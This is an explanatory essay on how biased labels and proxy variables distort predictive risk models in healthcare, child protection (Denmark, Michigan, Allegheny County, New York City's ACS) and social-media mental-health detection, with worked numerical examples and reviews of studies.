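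Later research has mostly looked for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a metric that looks for bias in the data before anyone adjusts the model. It uses learning curves, which plot how a model's performance changes as it gets more examples. Liu and colleagues address the legal question of whether an agency could have used another algorithm that was about as accurate but less unequal. Their example is care management, where illness and cost are two outcomes of the same patient. Hospitals still lack a routine check. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, researchers have published checklists but have not agreed on a quantitative method for testing models already in use.

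### A one-year-old and a fifteen-year-old in Denmark

Hospitals can compare a patient's costs with a blood test, but Danish child protection staff had no such measure when researchers built a model called Decision Support, inspired by the Allegheny tool. Danish law requires social workers to assess each report about a child within 24 hours, and reports rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019. The researchers tried the model on 208 cases in two municipalities in the winter of 2018–2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request for *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), but the developers declined to share their code or evaluation results.

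The developers used about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if any one of three things happened within 180 days of a report:

- the authorities placed the child outside the home;
- they received a severe report, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse of the child, a crime committed by the child, or a parent's substance abuse;
- they started a preventive measure under section 52 of the Social Services Act.

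Section 52 measures range from foster care to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club. The documents do not state which of these measures the developers counted. If they counted all of them, a child whose family accepted help would have the same label as a child beaten by a parent.

The formula suggests that the label was narrower than public statistics imply. Hansen and colleagues use those statistics to estimate that roughly 70% of the children would have had the label. The developers standardised their variables, and in a linear regression on standardised variables the constant equals the average outcome. The constant is 0.1175, which implies that only about 12% of reports led to the label. The public figures count every child with a measure in place at the end of the year, while the developers may have counted only new measures, or only some kinds.

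The formula subtracts the mean from each variable, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a weight. It then adds all the terms to the constant. For example, if a one-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, both with no earlier history, are each the subject of a report of physical or sexual abuse, the abuse term for both is 0.0212 × (1 − 0.0208) / 0.1428 = 0.1454. The age term for the one-year-old is 0.0541 × (1 − 9.6308) / 4.8251 = −0.0968.

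| Variable | Weight | Mean | SD | Adds for the one-year-old | Adds for the fifteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |
| Age | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 | −0.0968 | 0.0602 |
| Reports in past 90 days (0) | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0474 | −0.0057 | −0.0057 |
| Reports in past 180 days (0) | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 | −0.0252 | −0.0252 |
| Report of a crime by the child (0) | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |
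| Report of physical or sexual abuse (1) | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 | 0.1454 | 0.1454 |
| Report of a parent's substance abuse (0) | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 | −0.0063 | −0.0063 |
| Measures in past 180 days (0) | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |
| Placements in past year (0) | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Placements in past 5 years (0) | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 | −0.0019 | −0.0019 |
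| **Total** | | | | **0.1242** | **0.2812** |

The software converts each total into a score from 1 to 10, using cut-offs that split the predictions into ten equal groups. A total between 0.1103 and 0.1312 is a 6, and anything above 0.2367 is a 10. So the baby scores 6 and the teenager scores 10, although the allegation is the same and both files are empty.

In this formula, each year of age adds 0.0112, so being fifteen instead of one adds 0.157. That is more than the 0.148 added when a report alleges physical or sexual abuse rather than something outside the three severe types. A seventeen-year-old who has never been reported to the authorities would get an 8.

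Hansen and colleagues get a slightly higher score for the one-year-old, 8, because they include the current report in the two counts of recent reports. The fifteen-year-old's score stays at 10. The developers' documents describe these variables as *prior* reports, and a case from the trial fits that description. A social worker rated a two-year-old 9 out of 10 for suspected neglect, and the model gave the child a 1. The formula produces that 1 only if the counts are zero, and including the current report raises it to 2.

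Hansen and colleagues attribute the model's weight on age partly to who gets reported. Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them outside the home, and babies cannot tell a teacher what is happening to them. The label's definition probably adds to this, since it covers youth clubs and severe reports that the child committed a crime, neither of which applies to toddlers. Fifteen-year-olds may well get this label more often, as the model predicted. But a social worker with 24 hours to decide needs to know whether a child is in immediate danger, and a baby can do much less than a teenager about an abusive parent.

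Some of the other criticisms matter less. Hansen and colleagues object that the developers standardised the variables before splitting the data into training and test sets, which lets information leak from one to the other. This is bad practice, but it probably had little effect on the test result, because the means and standard deviations of 120,000 reports would barely change. They also object that the severe report types appear both as variables and in the label. A past report can legitimately predict a new one, but if two people report the same incident a week apart, the test counts the second report as a correct prediction of maltreatment even though the model has only predicted that the incident would be reported again.

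The tool could also create a feedback loop, because the social workers who influence placements and preventive measures see its scores. In the trial, one worker raised their own rating of a sixteen-year-old from 4 to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10.

The developers have since built a new version with a reported AUC of 0.84, but they paused further trials after legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful. The higher AUC does not resolve the objection about age, because AUC measures how well the model predicts its label.

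### Children with the same potential for maltreatment

If the label partly records staff decisions, we also need to know whether staff decide differently about children in equal danger. Comparing foster care rates is not enough, since the children may face different dangers. Comparing children with the same Y* raises the selective labels problem again, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed.

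Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, found a way around this with more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations from Michigan between 2008 and 2019. Michigan assigns calls to whichever screener has waited longest, and investigators take cases in rotation, so the families each one sees are close to a random sample. Some investigators remove almost no children. Nearly all of their cases therefore reveal what happens when a child stays home, and because assignment is close to random, the rate of later maltreatment in those cases is a good estimate for everybody's cases. The researchers extrapolate from these lenient decision-makers to the average for Black and for white children, and can then compare placements at equal Y*:

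Δ = P(placed | Black, Y* = 1) − P(placed | white, Y* = 1)

They calculate the same difference for children with Y* = 0 and average the two. Overall, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. This is a difference of 1.1 percentage points, which is small because placement is rare. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the difference and investigators for the rest.

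The difference was concentrated among children who would face further maltreatment at home. In that group, 8% of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4% of calls about white children. Among other children, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Baron and colleagues conclude that the system may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. They cite earlier work in Michigan which found that children at risk of further maltreatment were maltreated less, had less contact with the criminal courts as adults and did better at school if they were placed in foster care.

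Baron and colleagues also measure maltreatment indirectly. Their Y* is whether the agency investigates the child again within six months, which is a record made by the same system. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily, some of the Black children with a second investigation were never in danger, and the 8% would include needless removals. The same numbers would then suggest that the agency removes too many Black children, and the advice to it would be reversed.

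Some of the evidence favours the researchers' reading. In the Michigan data, investigators returned within six months to 17.5% of white children left at home and 14.3% of Black children, which isn't what one would expect if second investigations were inflated for Black families. This isn't decisive, because screeners are more likely to send on Black children than white children at equal risk, so the investigated Black families may include more low-risk ones. The researchers got similar results with longer and shorter periods and other kinds of contact with the agency, but these are all administrative records too. The findings about school and the courts are stronger evidence because child protection staff do not decide those outcomes.

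Even the race in a child's file is a label that somebody assigned. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) linked the Michigan data to school records in which families stated their own race, and found that investigators had recorded a different race for 8% to 9% of Black and white children. Most of these children were recorded as multiracial or "other", so earlier studies had dropped them. About 24% of the disparity in investigators' placement decisions appeared only when these children were included. The estimate is rough, because in a draft the total gap among children with potential for maltreatment was 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7.

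*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in national data, with a disparity five times larger among children with potential for maltreatment than among those without. The disparity shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children from the higher-risk group in foster care. Whether this was progress or a loss of protection depends on whether those children were in danger.

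### Do the scores track injuries?

Developers of these tools have a good answer to the criticism that they only predict paperwork. They can check the scores against data the agency does not control. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) linked Allegheny County's reports from 2010 to 2016 to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, and compared children in the top 5% of scores with children in the bottom half.

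The high-scoring children were more likely to come to the hospital with an injury. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* reports that the rate of injuries associated with abuse was 2.0 per 1,000 among high-scoring children and 0.2 per 1,000 among lower-scoring children. The researchers found no link between the scores and cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, so it is unlikely that high-scoring children turn up in hospital records more often for everything.

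A tenfold difference is strong evidence that the scores are related to real harm, and it shows that the model predicts more than bureaucratic habit. It doesn't show that most flags are right, since only 2.0 of every 1,000 top-scoring children had a recorded abuse injury. Many of the others may have suffered neglect, which seldom causes fractures, but the hospital data cannot confirm it. The comparison also omits everyone between the middle of the scale and the top 5%, including children who score 18 or 19, whose households can also come under the high-risk protocol.

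Injuries from any cause are more common, but they are a weaker sign of maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) found that hospitals had coded 3.2% of 260,294 English admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury as related to maltreatment. Busy roads and unsafe stairs also injure children, and poor families live with more of both. Since poor families also have longer files with public agencies, a model could predict injuries by detecting poverty. The cancer comparison does not rule this out, because hazards such as unsafe stairs cause injuries but not cancer.

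Codes for abuse are closer to the construct, but a doctor has to decide to use them. According to MDedge, a study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford University, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2024, found that clinicians were more likely to flag Black children's injuries as suspected abuse. A hospital label can therefore share some of the bias of the label it is meant to check, which makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than it seems.

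*Hospital injury encounters of children identified by a predictive risk model*, a summary by CSDA, the research centre whose staff worked on the study, reports that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children and that the system may be under-protecting them. If this means that white children had more injuries than Black children with the same scores, it resembles the unequal harm at equal scores that Obermeyer and colleagues found. It could also mean that the scores overstate the danger to Black children. Injury rates alone cannot show which reading is right, because what the county should do depends on how much danger justifies an investigation.

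Even unconfirmed reports to child protection carry information about danger. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a 2026 study, notes that they are highly predictive of later confirmed reports and of fatal injuries. The study tried to predict abuse and neglect from public health insurance claims and did poorly, with an AUC of 0.62, compared with the 0.78 it cites for Allegheny. The 0.78 seems to be the early figure that the county later corrected to 0.70. Some of the gap may also come from Allegheny's label being easier to predict, because an agency's past records are good at predicting its next decision.

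### Choosing and combining labels

The simplest improvement is to train the same model on several defensible labels and see who moves in and out of the at-risk category. Obermeyer and colleagues did this without new variables or methods. The choice of label matters little unless the category changes a lot, as it did for Black patients, in which case somebody has to justify the choice openly.

Combining labels can also help, but only if their errors are different. Cost understated the needs of patients with poor access to care, and adding a measure of health corrected some of that. The three Danish outcomes probably all became more common with age, so combining them did not cancel the error. The developers also used an "any of these" rule, which labels a child if any one record is positive, even the least reliable. A weighted index avoids this, but the data cannot show how many emergency visits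 should count as much as one chronic illness, so someone must decide.

An agency can also choose outcomes that its own staff do not decide, such as serious injury or death. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein built a model on New Zealand children born in 2010, scored all those born in 2011, and compared injuries and deaths in the top 10% and 20% with the rest. Scoring a whole year's births includes families nobody reported, and deaths are recorded whoever the parents are. But deaths and abuse injuries are so rare that they work better for checking a model than for training one. A group of 10,000 top-scoring children would supply only about 20 cases at a rate of 2 per 1,000. These outcomes also miss most neglect, the allegation in most discretionary calls in Allegheny.

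Hospital data can't easily replace outcomes at home, so some researchers estimate the missing outcomes. The Michigan method needs many decision-makers, cases assigned to them almost at random, and some decision-makers who almost never remove a child. A small county with four investigators who choose their own cases cannot use it. Its analysts can still report a range, as in the example with 500 uninvestigated calls, but a range from 10% to 60% may be too wide to guide decisions.

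Some critics would change the question these tools are built to answer instead of the label. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research which found that child welfare tools focus on a family's problems, predicting maltreatment risk and leaving out family strengths. One study it cites found tools that used parents' cooperation with caseworkers to predict risk, when they could have assessed whether the services worked. An agency that offers help needs to know who would benefit, and a high-risk family may gain less from a parenting class than a low-risk one. But benefit is the difference between what happens with the service and what happens without it, and no file records both for the same family. Estimating it takes a randomised trial, or staff assignments as close to random as Michigan's, and the trial would still need an outcome to measure.

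## Whose records feed the score, and what do the variables stand for?

Even a model with a perfect label can use only the records an agency holds, and agencies hold far more on some families than on others. Keddell (2019), in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, points out that a parent may pay privately for help with the problem that made abuse likely, or get help from friends and relatives. Neither kind of help appears in the administrative data.

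### The families with empty files

Suppose a county has 2,000 families. Half use public services and half pay privately. In each half, 200 families have a parent in treatment for addiction, and a child comes to harm in 50 of those 200 and in 50 of the other 800. The county learns of every harmed child, so the label is perfect. The only data it lacks are treatment records from private clinics.

| Families | Number | Children harmed | True rate | Treatment record on file? | Model's estimate |
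|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services, parent in treatment | 200 | 50 | 25% | Yes | 25% |
| Public services, no treatment | 800 | 50 | 6.3% | No | 8.3% |
| Private services, parent in treatment | 200 | 50 | 25% | No | 8.3% |
| Private services, no treatment | 800 | 50 | 6.3% | No | 8.3% |

The model can only separate families with a treatment record from families without one. Harm occurred in 50 of the 200 families with a record (25%) and in 150 of the 1,800 without (8.3%). If the county visits every family with an estimated risk above 10%, it visits the 200 families with a record, all of whom use public services. It reaches half of the harmed children in that group and none in the other, and 150 of the visits are needless. Both groups have a true rate of 10%, but the average estimate is 11.7% for public-service users and 8.3% for the other group.

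The estimates would still pass a standard accuracy check, because 25 of every 100 families that the model puts at 25% do have a harmed child. Adding a variable for "pays privately" would raise those families' estimate to 10%, their true average, but the county still could not identify the 200 among them whose risk is 25%.

A real county's label would probably be biased as well. If the county learned of 80% of harmed children in the public group and 40% in the private group, the estimates would become 20% for families with a treatment record and 4.4% for everyone else. Families with a record would look 4.5 times as risky as the rest, when they are actually three times as risky.

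Keddell cites several studies that compare official records with people's own reports. In one, 86% of white, 83% of African American and 79% of Hispanic youths in detention said they had been abused. Courts had a record of abuse for 12%, 19% and 7% respectively. Abuse was therefore most likely to appear in court records for African American youths and least likely for Hispanic youths. Young people in detention are not typical of all children, so these gaps may differ in size in the general population.

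Records also miss many cases in every group. New Zealand's child protection agency confirmed abuse for 10% of the children born there in 1998. A separate long-running New Zealand study, with a more representative sample, classified 10% of its participants as "definitely" abused and another 27% as "probably" abused.

Agencies can collect more data to fill such gaps, but the extra data tend to concern families they already know. Chicago dropped a tool that had rated 4,000 children as at least 90% likely to be seriously injured or killed. Keddell reports that one proposed remedy was to stop erasing reports that investigators had found no evidence for, because a model cannot learn from its false alarms if the agency deletes them. Some states erase these reports so that an old accusation doesn't count against a family if someone reports them again. Keeping the reports might have made the model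 more accurate while disadvantaging people who had been cleared, and it would have added no data about families who had never been reported.

### Deleting a variable does not delete its information

An agency can remove race, disability or income from a model, but other variables may carry the same information. Suppose that 12% of families with a disabled parent get the label and 2% of other families do, partly because professionals watch disabled parents more closely. The agency deletes disability and keeps a variable for using a certain public clinic. Among clinic users, 80% of families have a disabled parent, compared with 20% of everyone else. The model's estimates are then:

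- for clinic users, 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%
- for everyone else, 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

One proxy variable has restored six percentage points of the ten-point gap between the groups, and several together could restore nearly all of it. The deletion also shifted some errors onto other people, such as clinic users without a disability, who now score 10% instead of 2%.

But proxies can be good evidence. In the first example, families with a parent in addiction treatment had four times the risk of families without one, and the county could not have identified the 50 children it reached without the treatment records. Whether a proxy is good evidence depends on why it predicts the label. Addiction can lead a parent to hurt or neglect a child, so a treatment record is partly evidence of danger. But treatment also puts the parent in regular contact with staff who report concerns, so the record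 also reflects closer observation of the family. A model trained on the agency's own label cannot separate these two effects.

Whether a proxy for poverty belongs in a model also depends on the model's purpose. Poverty is direct evidence that a family needs help with the rent, so the proxy belongs in a model that allocates such help. Using it to identify violent parents requires separate evidence that poverty, or something associated with it, makes violence more likely.

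If a variable that should improve a model's accuracy doesn't, that is a warning sign. Keddell describes a New Zealand model whose developers left out health data because the data did not improve accuracy, although parents' mental illness and drug use are well-known predictors of abuse. She suggests that the model may have been reproducing the agency's patterns of surveillance. Another possible explanation is that the families' child protection records already contained most of the same information.

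### New York City's severe harm model

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can double-check only about 3,000 of them. Since May 2018, a model has helped choose which ones. ACS built it in-house with academic advisers after the deaths of two children, according to Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council.

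Weiner and Chor (2019), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, describe an early version of the model. ACS used data on about 200,000 children whose investigations ended in 2013 or 2014. The label was whether ACS confirmed a new allegation of severe harm to the child within two years, which happened for 5.7% of the children. The model scores every child in an open investigation, and the highest score becomes the score for the investigation, much as in Allegheny County.

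Few people outside the agency knew what went into the score until a news organisation obtained an internal audit through a public records request. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* reports that the model used 279 variables. The online magazine Defector lists some more of them, including the state of the home and a parent's "financial resource management". Many could predict confirmed harm for more than one reason:

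| Variable | How it might indicate danger | What else it might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood (borough, zoning area, community district) | Local stress, few services | Race, income, how closely ACS watches the area |
| Mother's age | Less experience or support | Income |
| Caretaker's physical and mental health | Difficulty caring for a child | Disability, use of public clinics |
| Number and ages of siblings | Strain on the parents | More people who can prompt a report |
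| Earlier investigations, including those that found nothing | Danger that ACS missed before | Hostile callers, or a family that professionals see often |

Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother, told The Markup that she grew up in foster care and checked herself into a psychiatric ward after her first child was born. ACS later took that child, and its records on her family mention her history of mental illness. A mother with the same symptoms who was raised by her own parents and saw a private psychiatrist would probably have much less on file. Hamblin cannot find out whether the model flagged her, because ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when it flags a case.

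The child's race was among the variables that Weiner and Chor listed in 2019. By the time of the audit that The Markup obtained, ACS had stopped using race but kept geographic variables, which, according to the audit, "may act as partial proxies for race". People report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, and in the audit's assessment the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases".

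The best evidence for the model also comes from the audit, which found that the model predicted severe harm in past cases more accurately than the rules ACS had used before, such as choosing cases with a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. Those rules were also proxies, and cruder ones, so going back to them would not have removed proxies from the reviews.

Defector objects that a variable for parents "unable/unwilling to meet child's basic needs" treats poverty as bad parenting. The objection is weaker for this model because its label covers only physical and sexual abuse, so the variable gets weight only if it helps to predict those. The objection applies better to some of the agency's newer models, whose label is any confirmed report, including neglect. Neglect was the only allegation in 75% of ACS cases in 2023.

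Most flags are nevertheless wrong. One cut-off in Weiner and Chor's slides flags half of the children who have the outcome and 12% of those who do not. In a group of 1,000 children, it would flag about 28 of the 57 with the outcome and 113 of the 943 without it, so about one flag in five would be correct. The unit uses a stricter cut-off for reviews, taking only about the top 6% of cases, but according to the audit the predictions are still "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

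The agency's main defence is that it uses the score only to choose which investigations get a second look. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, and staff make every decision about the family. The reviewers look for gaps in required work and ask the field office to fix them, which could protect a child or correct a careless investigation.

The defence is accurate about what the score does, but an ACS spokesperson told The Markup that a review can lead to more interviews with relatives and other contacts, referrals to services, or a consultation with the agency's family court lawyers. ACS has not studied how reviews affect outcomes such as removals, and the spokesperson said that it could not feasibly design an experiment to test this. ACS could still learn something by comparing cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it.

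ACS has since retrained the model. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual disclosure that city law requires, lists the new training data as 815,284 observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. The much-quoted description of the model as trained on 2013 and 2014 cases is therefore out of date. The period for the label has also changed, from 18 months in the office's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* for 2021 to 24 months now.

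Reporting and policy have changed since 2014, so an old model drifts out of date. Retraining on newer data corrects for this, but from 2018 the model was already choosing cases for review, and those reviews may have affected the data. If reviews led investigators to confirm more allegations, the newer data make flagged families look more dangerous than they were, but if reviews prevented harm, the data make those families look safer than they would be without a review.

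The 2026 disclosure describes the inputs only as the agency's own administrative data on past and current child welfare involvement, including time in foster care. It does not list the variables, so outsiders cannot tell whether neighbourhood or a caretaker's health is still among them. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the state comptroller found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from a 2023 audit of its use of AI.

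ACS reported six tools for 2025, up from two in 2021. One ranks families who already receive ACS support services by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter within a year, and ACS uses the ranking to help decide which families are offered one of 100 housing vouchers. A proxy for poverty is legitimate in this kind of model because the vouchers are meant for families who can't afford a home.

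*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) draws on more than 1,200 pages of documents about ACS's modelling and on interviews with 12 Black parents, each interviewed three times (39 interviews, according to the abstract). Washington identifies zip code, use of services and case history as proxies for race. Some parents said that a flag had moved them up the queue for public housing, while others described coercive investigations, particularly in cases involving domestic violence. Because ACS does not tell families about its flags, the interviews are better evidence of how parents experienced the agency than of which decisions the score changed.

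### When an extra variable makes the model worse

When a label is biased, adding a variable to a model can improve its predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the construct the label stands for, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model every variable they have, expecting a useful one to improve the predictions and a useless one to get little weight. With a biased label, this can make the model worse at predicting the construct.

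Take two districts of 10,000 families each. In both, 1,000 families have harmed a child in the past, half of those will do so again within two years, and no other family will. The agency watches one district much more closely. There it has a report on 800 of the 1,000 families with past harm, plus 800 mistaken reports on other families. In the other district it has 200 correct reports and 50 mistaken ones. It will confirm 80% of new harm in the closely watched district and 20% in the other. These are the families with a report on file:

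| | Closely watched district | Lightly watched district |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a report on file | 1,600 | 250 |
| Of these, families with real past harm | 800 | 200 |
| Families who will harm a child again | 400 (25%) | 100 (40%) |
| Families whose new harm the agency will confirm | 320 (20%) | 20 (8%) |

A report is weaker evidence of risk in the closely watched district because families there get reported more easily. Among families with a report, those in the lightly watched district are therefore at higher true risk, even though those in the closely watched district are more likely to receive the label.

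A model that uses only the report gives all 1,850 families the same estimate, 340 / 1,850 = 18.4%. Adding the district changes the estimates to 20% in the closely watched district and 8% in the lightly watched one. These match the label rates exactly but are further from the true rates overall, as the average squared distance rises from 101 to 160 (in squared percentage points). If the agency can visit 250 of these families and follows the model with the district, it visits only the closely watched district and finds about 63 families who will harm a child again. It would find about 68 by choosing at random and 100 by visiting the lightly watched district.

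The general result uses Y for the label and Y* for the construct, as before. X stands for the variables already in the model, Z for the extra one, and Ŷ for the prediction of the label from both. When we add Z, the average squared error in predicting Y* changes by

[E Var(Y | X) − E Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2 · E Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)

The part in square brackets is the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the new predictions move in the same direction as the truth. In the example the bracket is 16.8 and the covariance is −21.0, so the error rises by 16.8 + 42.1 = 58.9, from 101 to 160. A single variable Z that enters the model linearly is better left out if, among people who are alike on X, it is linked to the label in one direction and to the construct in the other, or not linked to the construct at all. If both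 links run in the same direction, Z helps only when the covariance is more than half of the bracket.

The researchers illustrate this with policing, where arrest is the label and crime is the construct it stands for. They had 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and knew who was later rearrested. Nobody observes all crime, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. They then added a variable for whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. This made predictions of crime worse if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The simulation cannot establish which assumption holds in the county.

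Their second test included a measure of the construct, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had in the following year. They used the public version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues, which contains artificial records modelled on real patients, and trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 variables. The other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details but keeping current health. At every programme size, the smaller model would enrol more of the patients who had at least three chronic illnesses that year. It would also enrol more Black patients.

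Small models are not better in general, because more information normally helps when the label differs from the construct only by random error. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on how Z relates to the construct, which an agency usually cannot see. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the construct for a small sample, or testing the model under a range of plausible assumptions.

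The case for removing neighbourhood from New York's score depends on whether ACS detects harm more readily in some areas than in others. Keddell cites a New Zealand study in which the local office handling a case was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors of whether staff confirmed abuse, after controlling for the others. That is a reason to distrust location as a variable. But if children in some districts really do suffer more violence than other children with similar files, removing neighbourhood would leave some of them unnoticed. ACS could check this by comparing hospital injuries across districts, much as researchers in Allegheny County checked the scores there against hospital injuries.

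### How proxies and biased labels combine

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how much each of these problems matters by adding it to seven well-known datasets. Five are tables covering income, reoffending, crime in local communities, employment and credit. The other two contain chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The researchers added the problems only to the training data and tested each model on unaltered data.

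They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of actual positives the model finds. Positives are mostly desirable outcomes, such as a high income or good credit, or a diagnosis that brings treatment. To simulate missing people, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label bias, they changed some or all of that group's positive labels to negative.

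To measure proxies, the researchers trained a second model to predict a person's group from the other variables. They call this model's AUC the sAUC. The closer it is to 1, the more the other variables reveal about the group. The table shows average gaps over ten runs, using logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

| Dataset and groups | sAUC | Gap with no added bias | Gap with the group removed from training | Gap with 20% of its positives flipped | Gap with all its positives flipped |
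|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime, by race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Credit, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
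| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Flipping labels widened the gap most where proxies were strong. In the four datasets with an sAUC above 0.9, flipping every positive label in the group raised the gap to between 0.48 and 0.67. In the two with an sAUC below 0.7, the change was not statistically significant. When the researchers removed the variables most closely related to the group, one at a time, label bias widened the gap less.

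This happens because a model that can identify the group's members can learn to treat their positives as negatives. If it can't identify them, the flipped labels act like errors spread across everyone, and the model becomes less likely to predict a positive for anyone. In the employment data, the model found fewer true positives in both groups. Weak proxies therefore narrowed the gap by spreading the errors across both groups, without helping the people the model missed.

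Removing the whole group from training changed the gap much less in most of the datasets. Leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap than training with 20% of its positives flipped in six of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences were well within the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this as an excuse to leave people out of datasets. The finding also does not apply to the county with empty files, because every family there was in the data and one group's treatment records were missing.

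The flipped labels represent unrecorded harm, such as abuse in families with little official contact. Critics of ACS mostly worry about the opposite error, recorded harm that never happened, which these experiments did not test.

The experiments also make proxies look easier to remove than they may be in practice. Dropping one variable from the income data greatly reduced the gap by marital status, but that dataset has a column showing whether a person is a husband or wife. In a file like New York's, clues to a family's race are more likely to be spread over many of the 279 variables. ACS could measure them together by training a second model to predict race from the rest of the file. A high sAUC would show that any racial bias in confirmed allegations could pass into the scores almost as easily as if race were still a variable, though it would not by itself show that the scores are wrong.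 Ceccon and colleagues set no level at which an sAUC becomes unacceptable.

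## Can text by or about a person show that they are vulnerable?

Text seems to show how somebody is doing more directly than their neighbourhood or an old case file does. A person may write online that they can't get out of bed, or a police officer may note that a caller has nowhere to sleep. Software can read millions of such passages, but it has to learn from examples which ones are by or about people who are depressed, suicidal or homeless, and researchers have to choose those examples.

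### How researchers build a "depressed" class

Social media posts don't come with medical records attached. Researchers therefore use something that a user did, wrote or reported as the label, usually in one of these ways:

| Label | Whom or what it selects |
|---|---|
| Follows a support account or posts in a support forum | People interested in the condition, including relatives, clinicians and charities |
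| Writes "I was diagnosed with…" | People willing to announce a diagnosis in public, truthfully or not |
| Annotators judge the posts | Posts that sound depressed to a reader |
| Scores above a cut-off on a questionnaire | People who report enough symptoms and agree to share their posts |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | People who reached a clinician and agree to share their posts |

Labeling people by the forum they post in takes the least work. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) uses 54,412 posts from five forums on the discussion site Reddit and treats the forum's name as the poster's condition, although one of the forums, r/OffMyChest, isn't named after a condition. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) draws its comparison posts from forums on subjects such as sports, politics,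 travel and bicycle touring. Phrases like "my psychiatrist" are common in the mental health posts, so a model can separate the two groups by topic, but it may not be able to tell which people posting about cycling are depressed.

An online post announcing a diagnosis is better evidence, but people choose whether to write one, and many patients never do. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), which follows people with any of eight conditions before and after they disclose, warns against treating such posts as verified diagnoses.

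Evaluation can be circular when annotators label the posts. If an annotator labels a post as depressed because it sounds hopeless, and a model then learns to recognise hopeless posts, the model's accuracy measures its agreement with the annotator. Some subtypes of depression can also be easy to classify. In *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, models scored almost perfectly on postpartum and psychotic depression, probably because those posts mention childbirth or hallucinations.

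Some researchers use another model to annotate the text. In *Mental Health Self-Disclosure on Social Media throughout the Pandemic Period* (2025), software gave every Reddit comment one of seven labels, such as anxiety, bipolar or depression. There was no "none of these" label, so even comments with no sign of distress were given one of the seven. Most comments were labelled as depression. The researchers acknowledge the gap and plan to add the missing label.

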